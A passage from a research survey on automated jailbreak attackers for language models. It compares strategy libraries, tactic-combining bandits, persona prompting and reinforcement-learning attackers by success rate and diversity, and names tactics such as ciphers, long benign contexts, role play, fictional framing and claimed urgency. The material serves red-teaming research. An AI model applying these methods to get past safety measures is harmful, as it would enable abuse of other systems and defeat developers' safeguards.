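Many of those trillions of instructions must be nearly equivalent, since two similar appeals to authority add little to each other. Even so, some apparent discoveries can be explained as combinations of techniques already on a list. Liu, Li and colleagues' example of a strategy their attacker found on its own combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users, and Zeng and colleagues' list already contained both techniques.

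*JPRO* (2025), a paper on models that accept images as well as text, reports that an attacker with a finite tactic library can produce varied attacks quickly. Against GPT-4o, the attacker needed an average of 11.7 attempts to find five unique attacks for a request, fewer than any other method compared.

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with a library of existing strategies and let an attacker refine, combine and add to them. This raised the average success rate by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. One of the new strategies presents a request as an unfinished document for the target to complete. The gains suggest that the original library left weaknesses undiscovered, but some of the improvement may come from better versions of old strategies.

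Libraries that an attacker builds for itself have gaps too. When Liu, Li and colleagues added seven human-designed strategies to their attacker's own library, the attacker's success rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 88.5% to 93.4%.

A fixed list can help to widen an attacker's range if developers use it to reward variety. Song and colleagues sorted strategies into seven broad categories and gave their attacker extra reward for using those that its other successful attempts rarely used. They also rewarded distance between embeddings. For the same number of successes, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as the *SEMA* attacker, which was trained without a diversity reward. The list-based reward contributed less than the distance reward. In a smaller test, removing the list-based reward lowered the attacker's embedding diversity from 0.259 to 0.235, while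 removing the distance reward lowered it to 0.177.

### An experiment that would isolate the list

To measure the effect of the list, a researcher could train several versions of one attacker that differ only in the number of strategies they learn. One version might learn 5 strategies from 240 examples each and another 40 strategies from 30 examples each, so that both train on 1,200 examples. Each would get 400 attempts per request against the same target, with the same judge. The researcher would need to repeat this with several randomly chosen short lists, since five strategies could happen to work well against a particular target. The researcher would also test the untrained model without a list as a baseline.

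The researcher would then count the distinct strategies in an equal number of successes from each version, using labels from an independent list. Successes that used a strategy missing from the attacker's own list would be the most informative. If the versions with short lists kept finding these, the model's general knowledge would be making up for the missing entries. Finding few of them would suggest that the list limits the attacker's range. Repeating the experiment with training sets that contain only successes would show how much of the narrowing comes from that selection.

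Several studies have come close to isolating the effect of a fixed list, but none changed only the attacker's own list and then counted the different strategies that succeeded. For Siren, Zhao and Zhang compared agents trained on one or both of two conversation plans, but they measured success rate, not range. Liu, Li and colleagues also measured success rate when they added seven strategies. Guo and colleagues varied whether the attacker had stored examples, and Hu and colleagues varied which examples it had, but neither team varied a list of strategies. Song and colleagues varied the number of strategies on their list, but they used the list only to calculate rewards and never gave it to the attacker.

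## Do attackers that collect their own strategies find more?

If a predefined list of strategies limits an attacker, letting the list grow should help. Several teams have tried this without retraining the attacker model. They instead change the material it works from, which may be a record of its own successes, tactics copied from real users, or a new program for combining known techniques.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

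Liu, Li and colleagues gave AutoDAN-Turbo no strategies to begin with. An attacker model writes any prompts it can for a request, and a scoring model rates how harmful each of the target's answers is. The program then picks two attempts from the log. If one scored higher, its prompt is assumed to contain a strategy that the other lacks. Another model compares the two prompts and writes a name and definition for that strategy, with the higher-scoring prompt as the example.

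Suppose the library chatbot refuses to answer "How does the novel end?" but gives a strong hint when a user claims to be a reviewer with a deadline tonight. The summarising model might store the difference as "professional urgency".

AutoDAN-Turbo files each strategy under the answer that the weaker prompt received. When the target later gives a similar answer, the program retrieves the matching strategies and ranks them by how much they raised the score. If one of them had a large effect, the attacker must use it. If several had moderate effects, the attacker receives them all and may combine them. If none had much effect, the program tells it to avoid them and try something else. The first prompt for each request uses no stored strategy, because there is no answer to match yet.

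The team started the library with 50 requests and then ran through HarmBench's 400 text requests five times, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass. For the final test they froze the library, which made it as fixed as a list written by people, and attacked the same 400 requests again. The test requests had therefore helped to shape the library, but this overlap seems to have mattered little, since the success rate fell by less than four percentage points on requests from other datasets.

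### Success rates and library size

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, the best of the five earlier attacks in the comparison. The 74.3% gain mentioned earlier is the relative difference between these figures. The gap was 37 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo but only five on Gemini Pro.

Rainbow Teaming's eight strategies include emotional manipulation and wordplay. It is a quality-diversity search, which aims to collect a good attack of every kind instead of the single best one. The comparison measured only how many requests each method succeeded on, so it doesn't show which found the wider range of attacks.

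AutoDAN-Turbo collected 73 strategies with Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, as the attacker and 56 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. The smaller library had a slightly higher average success rate, 57.7% compared with 56.4%, so a library with more strategies is not necessarily more effective.

How far a library grows seems to depend heavily on the attacker model. In another experiment, Liu, Li and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B, then tried to expand it against seven targets. Llama 2 7B added no strategies, even against new targets. Six other attacker models started from the same 21 strategies and added between two and 14, which raised their success rates by 0.8 to 4.9 points. The team ran every model with randomness turned off, which may have kept the attackers from trying unusual prompts.

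A larger attacker model can also stop finding new strategies. The researchers let AutoDAN-Turbo run until 3,000 attempts in a row had produced no new strategy, then added the seven human-designed strategies mentioned earlier, which came from academic papers. With Llama 3 70B attacking GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 93.4%, or about 20 more requests out of 400. The library grew from 56 strategies to 70, so AutoDAN-Turbo produced at least seven of the additions itself. Adding the same seven human-designed strategies at the start helped less, giving a success rate of 90.2% and a library of 63.

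Four of the seven papers describe disguising a request with ciphers, pictures made of text characters or a mixture of languages. AutoDAN-Turbo can only store a strategy that its attacker model has used in a prompt, and a model that writes persuasive English may rarely try a cipher without being told to.

The method also succeeded on only 3.0% of requests against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1. HarmBench's simplest automated attack, in which a model writes prompts without feedback from the target, succeeded on 4.1% against both.

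### Strategies from real users

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) takes its strategies from ordinary chatbot users whom nobody had asked to attack anything. The team searched two public collections of conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. After reading around 200 of them, the researchers defined 35 tactics by hand, and GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these and any others. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the team grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters.

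These clusters are much narrower than the techniques on Zeng and colleagues' list. WildTeaming analysed 398 persuasive prompts from a version of their method in the same way and found 118 clusters, although the list has only 40 techniques. WildTeaming's library is large, but its 5,688 clusters can't be compared directly with the 40 techniques on the list.

To attack a target, Mixtral 8x7B rewrites a request using four tactics from the collection. One tactic is always the same because PAIR also uses it, and the program picks the other three at random. Two filters discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or become harmless.

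The team wanted to reward an attacker for finding several weaknesses per request, which an ordinary ASR doesn't do. They therefore gave each method 30 attempts at every request and calculated

A = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5,

where aᵢ is the share of requests for which the method found at least i different successes. Two successes count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. Suppose an attacker finds at least one success for all of ten requests, two for eight of them, three for six, four for four and five for two. Its ordinary ASR is 100%, but A is 60%.

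| Target | WildTeaming, ordinary ASR | PAIR, ordinary ASR | WildTeaming, A | PAIR, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.0% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% | 88.7% | 65.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% |

The two methods were about equally good at finding one or two different successes, but WildTeaming's lead grew as the number required rose to five. AutoDAN, an earlier method that evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, had an ordinary ASR of around 90% on four open models, but its A was close to 20%. A method that always found exactly one distinct success would score 20%.

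The measure can count two versions of the same strategy as different. In Song and colleagues' tests, prompts that shared both an intent and a persuasion technique had an average similarity of about 0.7, below the threshold. Those tests used other embedding models, so the comparison is rough. The WildTeaming team also counted clusters of tactics among all the successful attacks, and found 39 for WildTeaming and 29 for PAIR on GPT-4, and 55 and 27 on Vicuna.

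WildTeaming's library doesn't grow during an attack, and the program doesn't adapt to the target's answers. PAIR does adapt to them, but it keeps revising the same prompt, so its successful attacks tend to resemble one another. The result therefore supports using a long and varied list of strategies more than it supports discovering them through trial and error.

### Learning which tactics to combine

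In Adaptive Instruction Composition, Zymet and colleagues replaced WildTeaming's random draw with the small neural network described earlier. The network works as a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards.

The network has 2,201 weights in its simplest version, which combines one harmful request with one tactic. For each candidate combination, it predicts an average reward μ and a variance σ² that reflects how uncertain the prediction is. The bandit then draws a random score for each candidate from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and picks the candidate with the highest score. An unfamiliar combination has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes picked even if its predicted average is low. A setting called λ controls the width of the distributions, and therefore how much the bandit explores.

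The researchers compared random selection with a "subtle" bandit that explores widely and an "aggressive" one that concentrates on what has worked. They made 10,000 attempts with each method against Llama 3 70B. The table includes only successful attacks.

| Selection | Successes | Different requests | Different tactics | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
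| Subtle | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The aggressive bandit had by far the most successes, but it succeeded with each request about four times on average. It chooses both the request and the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by settling on requests that the target answers readily. Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about easier goals therefore applies. Zymet and colleagues also found that the bandit narrowed its choice of requests much more than its choice of tactics, and inferred that the targets' defences depend more on the subject of a request than on the tactic.

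The subtle bandit's results are better evidence of a wider range. It succeeded on about 50% more requests and with 60% more tactics than random selection, and its attacks were hardly more alike. But when the team grouped its successful tactics by meaning, they found only nine families, including role play, fictional framing and obfuscation.

Another test gave the bandit fixed requests from HarmBench and let it choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts per request. It succeeded on 93.4% of requests against Llama 3 70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a figure the team took from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. The team didn't report a result for random tactics. If each random attempt had the same independent 8.8% chance of success as in the earlier experiment, at least one of 150 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Many HarmBench requests are probably harder than that,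 but without a random-tactic baseline the test can't show how much the bandit's training contributed.

### Changing the program as well as the list

*AutoRISE* leaves the procedure that turns strategies into prompts to a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, which edits a Python program that generates attacks. After each edit, the program runs for five minutes against the target, and three judge models from different companies vote on the answers. The agent keeps an edit if it improves this score and undoes it otherwise:

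S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered).

Every component lies between 0 and 1. Diversity is the average embedding distance between prompts, and novelty is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the previous three cycles.

The researchers also tested how much freedom the agent needs. Three versions started with the same nine techniques and ran for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add techniques to the library, and the third could rewrite the whole program. The table gives averages for cycles 18 to 30. The last column shows the part of the score that doesn't come from success. It is calculated from the other two figures and has a maximum of 0.40.

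| What the agent could change | Success rate | Score S | Score without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Numbers and the library | 64% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| The whole program | 79% | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Adding techniques raised the success rate, and rewriting the program raised it further. Neither increased variety much, since the most restricted version scored highest on the components other than success. The library version added seven techniques, but each raised novelty for only a cycle or two, and diversity levelled off at around 0.40 even as the library grew.

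The agent with full access wrote eight new ways of building prompts, each combining at least two of the original techniques. It also changed how often the program attempted each category of harm and matched techniques to categories. Like the aggressive bandit, it could therefore succeed more often partly by choosing easier requests, although its best cycle still covered all eight categories.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* changes who appears to be asking. It builds on TAP, in which an attacker writes several variations of a prompt, keeps the best and varies them again. A language model invents six characters, such as a curious student or a medical expert, and rewrites the request to suit each one. The method then runs a separate TAP search for each character, using two strategies from a fixed list of 12.

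The persona method, with Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, raised the success rate against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 57.7% to 97.3% on 50 AdvBench requests. The number of successful prompts per request rose from 0.72 to 2.98. TAP's successes relied heavily on role play, while the persona method's were spread more evenly over the 12 strategies.

Adding the strategies to TAP without the personas accounted for 34.7 points of the 39.6-point increase in success rate. The personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts. Ordinary TAP gives its attacker only two fixed examples, so most of the increase in success rate came from using a longer predefined list. Giving each persona three or four strategies instead of two made little difference.

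### New strategies or new combinations?

The clearest discoveries came from people. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists tactics that it says researchers had not systematically documented, including hiding a harmful request in humour and opening the harmful content with a disclaimer, but the users who wrote the prompts already knew them. Adaptive Instruction Composition chooses from the same collection and isn't designed to add to it, and the persona method uses only its 12 strategies.

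AutoDAN-Turbo has the best claim to inventing strategies, since it starts with none. However, its attacker model was trained on a great deal of human writing, and the strategy that the paper displays most prominently combines two of the listed persuasion techniques mentioned earlier. A newly named strategy may not be new either. The summarising model can avoid repeating strategies already in the library, because it is given their names and definitions, but it doesn't check whether a strategy already exists elsewhere.

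The techniques that worked for AutoRISE depended on the target. Three of its original techniques produced 90% of the jailbreaks against four moderately defended models. But the original techniques stalled at 1–2% success against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, and the agent turned to two others. One hides the request in a cipher explained by examples in the prompt, and the other puts many harmless questions and answers before the request. These two produced 97% of the jailbreaks in that run.

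Neither idea was entirely new. Liu, Li and colleagues had listed ciphers and very long contexts among known human strategies in 2024, and the AutoRISE agent's instructions included a list of attack techniques and hints for attacking strong models. Adapting the ideas to the target still helped. The 200 best prompts from that run succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4, while none of eight existing prompt sets exceeded 1.4%. This gap exaggerates the advantage because the researchers had developed their prompts against GPT-5.4 and sent the others unchanged. On GPT-5.2, which they had not used in development, their prompts succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best existing set.

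Developers benefit from finding any attack strategy that still works, even an old one. A strategy's novelty matters more for judging whether self-collecting attackers can discover strategies that people would miss, and for defences trained on strategies that people already know.

### Budgets and costs

An attacker can also find more jailbreaks just by making more attempts. The table shows whether the main comparison for each method used equal budgets.

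| Method | Compared with | Equal budget? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Rainbow Teaming | same total number of iterations | about 50,000 queries to reach its final success rates; four A100 GPUs for the largest models |
| WildTeaming | PAIR | 30 attempts per request for each | GPT-4 analysis of about 16,850 prompts beforehand |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | random selection | 10,000 attempts for each | 70 to 120 GPU-hours per run |
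| AutoRISE | its own restricted versions | 30 five-minute cycles for each | $116 for its two main runs |
| Personas | TAP | no, 90 queries per request against 56 | 62 queries with near-duplicates removed |

Liu, Li and colleagues also compared AutoDAN-Turbo with PAIR and TAP, but not Rainbow Teaming, at several query budgets. After ten queries per request, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.3% of requests against Llama 3 70B, PAIR on 9.5% and TAP on 9.3%. After 125 queries, the success rates were 63.8%, 21.5% and 24.4% respectively. PAIR and TAP had stopped improving by 25 queries, so a growing library of strategies helped mostly in long searches.

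After building its strategy library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of only 6.7 queries for each success, while PAIR and TAP each needed about 52. These figures exclude the queries used to build the library, which are worthwhile only if a tester reuses it for many requests or models.

The effect of a roughly equal budget on the persona method depends on the attacker model. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* tested a lower-budget version that discards prompts too similar to earlier ones.

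| Attacker | TAP: success | TAP: queries | Personas, cheaper version: success | Personas, cheaper version: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 94.6% | 62 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69 | 96.1% | 70 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 87.3% | 96 |

With the first two attackers, the persona method succeeded far more often than TAP and used nearly the same number of queries. With Granite 3.3 8B, the persona method used more than twice as many queries as TAP and did slightly worse. Granite already did well with TAP, and 44% of the prompts it wrote for the personas were too similar to earlier ones to keep, compared with 35% for Llama.

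## Does reinforcement learning free an attacker from its list?

Reinforcement learning can in principle take an attacker beyond any list, because the attacker learns from prompts it writes itself. If it happens to write a prompt unlike all the stored examples and the judge scores the result well, reinforcement learning makes that prompt more probable, which imitation would not do. For example, an attacker that happens to ask the library chatbot for a quiz, and gets the ending, will ask for quizzes more often, even if none of its examples did.

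The attacker still has to write such a prompt at least once. At the rates in the earlier quiz example, it would get one success to learn from in about 2,000 attempts.

Many recent attackers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each intent, the attacker writes a group of prompts that earn rewards R₁ to R_G, and each prompt gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of four prompts succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four succeed, every advantage is 0, even if the prompts are near-copies of each other, so nothing pushes the attacker back towards variety.

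### Reward for success alone

An attacker with one reliable prompt can earn as much as an attacker with ten. The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model π_ref helps a little. With it, the objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence, and the distribution that maximises it is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β),

where R(x, y) is the average reward for prompt y. Two prompts that succeed equally often keep their original proportions, but small differences in success have large effects. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.04 in the last stage of their training. With that value and a reward of 1 for success, a prompt that works 80% of the time ends up about 12 times as probable as one that works 70% of the time, if they started out equal.

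Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker of this kind as a baseline, following a method from 2022. The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The reward was the score that OpenAI's moderation tool gave each answer, with a penalty for long prompts. As mentioned earlier, this attacker succeeded 96% of the time but had a diversity score of only 0.02. The researchers had also given it a specific goal for each attack, and its success rate at those goals was zero. It had learned to get a flagged answer whatever the goal, so its attacks lost variety in intent as well as in strategy.

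*SEMA* closes that loophole with a reward that depends on how well the final answer matches the original intent, but its attacks still have little variety. When Song and colleagues tested it against Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, it succeeded on 97.1% of requests within ten attempts, more than any of the eight other existing attackers they tested. Its diversity score, calculated with the intent erased, was 0.174, the lowest of the six existing multi-turn attackers. Predefined strategies can't explain the low diversity, since *SEMA* has none, and neither can a curated set of examples.

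Rewarding success doesn't always narrow an attacker this much. TROJail, which Xiong and colleagues also trained mainly for success, had the highest diversity score of the six, 0.340, possibly because it responds to the target's varying answers, while the *SEMA* attacker writes all its messages in advance. TROJail also succeeded on only 65.8% of requests, so it may have found fewer reliable prompts to concentrate on during training.

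### Rewarding difference from earlier attempts

The simplest remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty. Beutel and colleagues tested an existing method, usually called curiosity-driven red teaming, that penalises attacks similar to those in earlier batches. Its results were unstable, averaging 69% success over three training runs with a reported spread of 42 points.

Their own method first collects a wide range of goals. For jailbreaks, a language model turned 5,000 requests by human red teamers into goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging the target model's answer. The attacker receives a goal and an example attack, which usually doesn't work. Its reward is higher when its attack is close in meaning to the example. Because the examples vary, the attacks should vary too.

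In the full version, the attacker makes five attempts in a row at each goal and can see its earlier ones. The reward is a product:

R = success × closeness to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

No term in the reward refers to a named strategy. The closeness term applies only to the first attempt, and the difference term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied, repeating a successful attack gets little reward. Ignoring the brevity term, an attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.7 gets 0.42.

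The table shows how each type of training performed. "Any flagged answer" is the success rate measured with the moderation tool, and "assigned goal" is the rate measured with the goal's own question.

| Training | Diversity | Any flagged answer | Assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Success and novelty | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal questions and examples | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
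| The same, with five attempts in a row | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, rewarding difference in style only | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

The diversity rewards made the attacks more varied, with a moderate drop in flagged answers. But the most diverse attackers almost never achieved the goals they were given. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker struggled to satisfy both graders and often satisfied only the moderation tool. Some of the measured variety therefore comes from attacks that missed their goal.

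The method did better on prompt injection, where the goal's question was the only measure of success. The three trained versions achieved between 32% and 42% of their goals, with diversity scores of 0.20 to 0.21, close to the untrained model's 0.23. Their styles narrowed more, with style diversity falling from 0.78 in the untrained model to 0.62 in the best trained version.

### Searching over strategies

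Auto-RT, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to the strategy instead of the finished prompt. It trains the model that writes strategies and keeps the model that rewrites requests fixed. A strategy earns a high reward only if it works on many different requests, so the search favours general weaknesses over tricks that suit one request.

Rewards are rare in this search, especially against a well-defended target, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues added two mechanisms. First, the program checks each strategy for repetition and each rewritten request for a change of intent. If it finds either, it gives a penalty and doesn't evaluate the target's answer. Second, they fine-tuned copies of the target on harmful answers to weaken them. A prompt gets a reward of 1 if it works only on the chosen weakened copy and 2 if it also works on the real target, so the attacker gets some feedback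 before it first succeeds against the real target.

A prompt that works on a mildly weakened copy of the model should also work on a more heavily weakened one. When many prompts fail to do so, the fine-tuning has probably damaged the model's general abilities as well as its refusals. The researchers therefore choose the last copy before such failures become common.

The Auto-RT paper compares Auto-RT with three other ways of writing strategies, using 16 open models as targets. The table shows averages across the 16 models. The success rates are for each method's 100 best strategies, before and after the target was defended against the strategies from the first round. Lower similarity means more varied strategies.

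| Source of strategies | Success, first round | Success, after the defence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples in the prompt | 21.3% | 7.8% | 0.73 |
| Imitation of successful strategies | 23.3% | 6.2% | 0.87 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 16.0% | 0.57 |
| Auto-RT | 38.4% | 38.2% | 0.52 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was no better than imitation in the first round, but its strategies were much more varied and it lost less effectiveness when the target changed. It did not collapse as Beutel and colleagues' baseline did, probably because its objective already included constraints on repetition and changes of intent. Auto-RT beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 16.63 percentage points in the first round. The published abstract calls this an improvement of "up to 16.63%", which understates the largest gains, such as the rise in success rate from 6.2% to 48.2%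 against Gemma 2 2B.

Auto-RT was not the best method on every target. Against R2D2, a model trained to resist automated attacks, it succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the attacker with four examples in its prompt.

A fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people had an average success rate of 37.4%, nearly the same as Auto-RT's. The templates had an average similarity of 0.36, so by this measure they were considerably more varied than Auto-RT's strategies. But their success rate fell to 13.2% after the defence. In this experiment, reinforcement learning helped the attacker replace blocked strategies, but it did not find a wider range of strategies than people had already collected.

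### What the attacker knows at the start

Guo and colleagues trained Jailbreak-R1 in three stages, combining imitation and reinforcement learning. The first stage is the fine-tuning on 2,000 examples described earlier. To prepare the examples, the team removed prompts from WildTeaming's collection that were very long or had drifted from their intent, and used a clustering algorithm to pick a set that was as varied as possible. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote a new attack in the style of each selected prompt, along with the reasoning behind the attack.

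The second stage uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't depend on whether attacks work. The attacker receives 1 for a prompt that keeps the original intent, plus up to 1 for being unlike the other prompts in its group. In the third stage, it attacks three weakened versions of the target, from the weakest to the strongest. A successful prompt receives 1 plus its diversity reward, and a failed prompt receives nothing. Training directly against the unweakened target produced rewards too rarely for them to increase steadily.

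A version without the first stage was less diverse by the team's own measure, scoring 0.869 on GPT-3.5 compared with 0.978 for the full version. It also succeeded less often, on an average of 55.9% of requests across eight targets, compared with 65.2%.

Although the score has weaknesses, this result suggests that supervised examples don't inherently make attacks narrow. The version without examples needed an average of 1.72 attempts per success, compared with 2.05 for the version with them, as one would expect if it had settled on a few reliable prompts. However, the examples had been chosen for variety, so 2,000 examples of one strategy might well have made the attacks narrower.

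Jailbreak-Zero, a method by Hu and colleagues, starts without strategies or examples. It gives a general-purpose model, Gemma 3 27B, only a description of a category of forbidden content and asks it for a large number of prompts. In the main test, Gemma wrote 20,000 prompts for each of 14 categories. A smaller open model answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success only if all five answers were unsafe. The untrained attacker's average success rate was 21.1%, as reported earlier, and its rate exceeded 10% in nine categories.

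For tests on specific requests, the model wrote 1,000 prompts per request. The researchers tried them on two small open models and sent the best 30 to the target. At least one of the 30 succeeded for 99.5% of 200 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and for 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had no list of strategies and no training in attacks, so a capable model with a large enough search evidently needs neither to reach a high success rate. The result doesn't show how many different strategies the model used.

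The trained version learns from the attacker's own successes and failures, but it uses preference optimisation on a stored collection of them, which is closer to offline training than to the reinforcement learning described above. With near-duplicates removed and a preference for realistic wording, training raised average success to 48.4% and the number of distinct topics per category from 196 to 321. The researchers then retrained the target twice to refuse successful attacks, each time also retraining the attacker on fresh attempts. The retrained attacker still succeeded 39.4% of the time and covered 306 topics, while the untrained attacker fell to 13.7% and 165 topics.

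### A target that learns too

An attacker settles on one strategy partly because it keeps working. In Self-RedTeam, Liu, Jiang and colleagues let the defender learn at the same time as the attacker, so a repeated attack gradually stops earning rewards. A single model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request as an attack, then answers the attack without access to the reasoning behind it, and another model judges the result. Half of the 26,000 requests are harmless, and the attacker also earns a reward if it gets the defender to refuse one of those, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

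The paper derives a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game. Suppose every answer has a value to the defender between −1 and 1, a refusal is worth 0, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The defender can always get 0 by refusing, so the average value at equilibrium is at least 0. No prompt can then draw an answer worth less than 0, because the attacker would do better by switching to it. The guarantee does not cover the diversity of attacks, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

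The attacker did become more diverse in practice, with an effective count of 4.6 tactics, as reported earlier, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target attacker turned many unrelated requests into variants of a disinformation campaign, and it became less faithful to their original intent as training went on.

Training against an opponent that also learns doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make attacks diverse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained an attacker against a learning opponent but had it write its attacks without private reasoning first. Its attacks were the least diverse of all, even compared with those of the attacker trained against a fixed target. Reasoning may help the attacker consider alternatives before choosing one, but the paper doesn't test how it makes attacks more diverse.

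### CoFiBreak's two diversity rewards

Song and colleagues designed CoFiBreak to keep the high success rate of *SEMA* without its repetition. They start from the same kind of attacker, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on its own dialogues, and use the same 416 AdvBench requests and the same reward for success. For each request, the attacker writes 28 conversations of several turns, and a judge rates the target's last answer for its match with the intent (a), its compliance (κ) and its level of detail (δ), each from 0 to 1. The main part of the success reward is

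E = a · (κ + δ) / 2.

A detailed answer to the wrong question earns nothing, because a is 0.

Only conversations in the required format with E above 0.45 can earn a diversity reward. The others are still ranked by their success. Without this rule, an attacker could earn rewards for novel prompts that don't work.

The reward for neglected strategies depends on the seven broad categories mentioned earlier, which include gradual escalation, role play and obfuscation. A language model labels each turn of a conversation with any categories it uses. If pₖ is category k's share of a conversation's labels and p̄ₖ is its average share among the eligible conversations for that request, the reward is

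−Σₖ pₖ ln p̄ₖ − 0.3 · (−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

The first sum is large when the conversation uses categories that the rest of the group rarely uses. The second part is a small penalty for spreading one conversation over many categories. Suppose the group uses gradual escalation 80% of the time and role play 20%. The reward is 0.22 for a conversation that only escalates, 1.61 for one that only uses role play, and 0.71 for an even mixture. The reward for role play falls as it becomes more common, so the reward does not permanently favor it.

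An attacker could earn this reward with a few stock scripts, one for each category. The reward for varied content is meant to prevent that. It compares conversation embeddings after removing the directions that carry the intent. One part is 1 minus the similarity to the closest other eligible conversation for the same request, so a single near-copy makes this part small. The other part compares the conversation with its 16 nearest neighbours from recent training steps, which discourages using the same script for different requests.

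Training converts all four rewards to advantages and adds them, with a weight of 1 for success, 0.7 for neglected strategies and 0.21 for each content reward. The strategy judge and the embeddings are needed only in training and cost about $24 per run.

### CoFiBreak's results

On AdvBench, CoFiBreak's attacker succeeded on 98.8% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B within ten attempts, and its diversity score was 0.363, about twice *SEMA*'s 0.174. Both attackers had trained on most of these requests, so HarmBench is a better test of how they handle new ones. The table gives success rates for ten attempts on 159 HarmBench requests, using attacks written for Llama. The last column compares the number of distinct strategies in equal numbers of successful attacks.

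| Target | SEMA | CoFiBreak | Strategies found by CoFiBreak, relative to SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.3% | 35.2% | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.5% | 52.8% | 1.6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 89.9% | 2.0 times |

The strategy counts use the separate list of 397 labels described earlier, so CoFiBreak did not simply learn to produce the labels used to score it. Most of its lead over *SEMA* must come from using different strategies in different conversations, since its average of 3.07 strategies per conversation is only 15% above *SEMA*'s 2.67.

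More variety did not always mean more success. CoFiBreak's largest gain was on Claude Opus 4.6, where it succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests and *SEMA* on 24.4%. On the same requests, *SEMA* did better against GPT-5 mini (26.9% to 20.0%) and slightly better against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker trained on one target can be narrow and still do well on another target with the same weakness.

The most common successful strategies differed between models. Requests for step-by-step instructions and pressing for specific details often worked against Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared many of Claude's weaknesses but was more vulnerable to requests that stated the harmful aim openly. Fiction was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5 mini, so a tester who used only an attacker specialised in fiction would get a misleading picture of which model is safer.

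Song and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version against Llama 3.1 8B on 30 HarmBench requests. Diversity here is the average distance between attempts at the same request, calculated without erasing the intent.

| Version | Success, one attempt | Success, five attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No reward for neglected strategies | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
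| No reward for varied content | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Content reward without erasing the intent | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| Diversity rewards without the success threshold | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

Removing the threshold has the clearest effect, making the attacker the most diverse of all the variants but much less likely to succeed on a single attempt. Differences in success within five attempts are small, given that one request is worth 3.3 percentage points. Removing either diversity reward also lowered success on a single attempt, which suggests that diversity and success need not conflict when the diversity rewards are moderate. But roughly doubling the weights of those rewards reduced success within five attempts from 93.3% to 73.3%.

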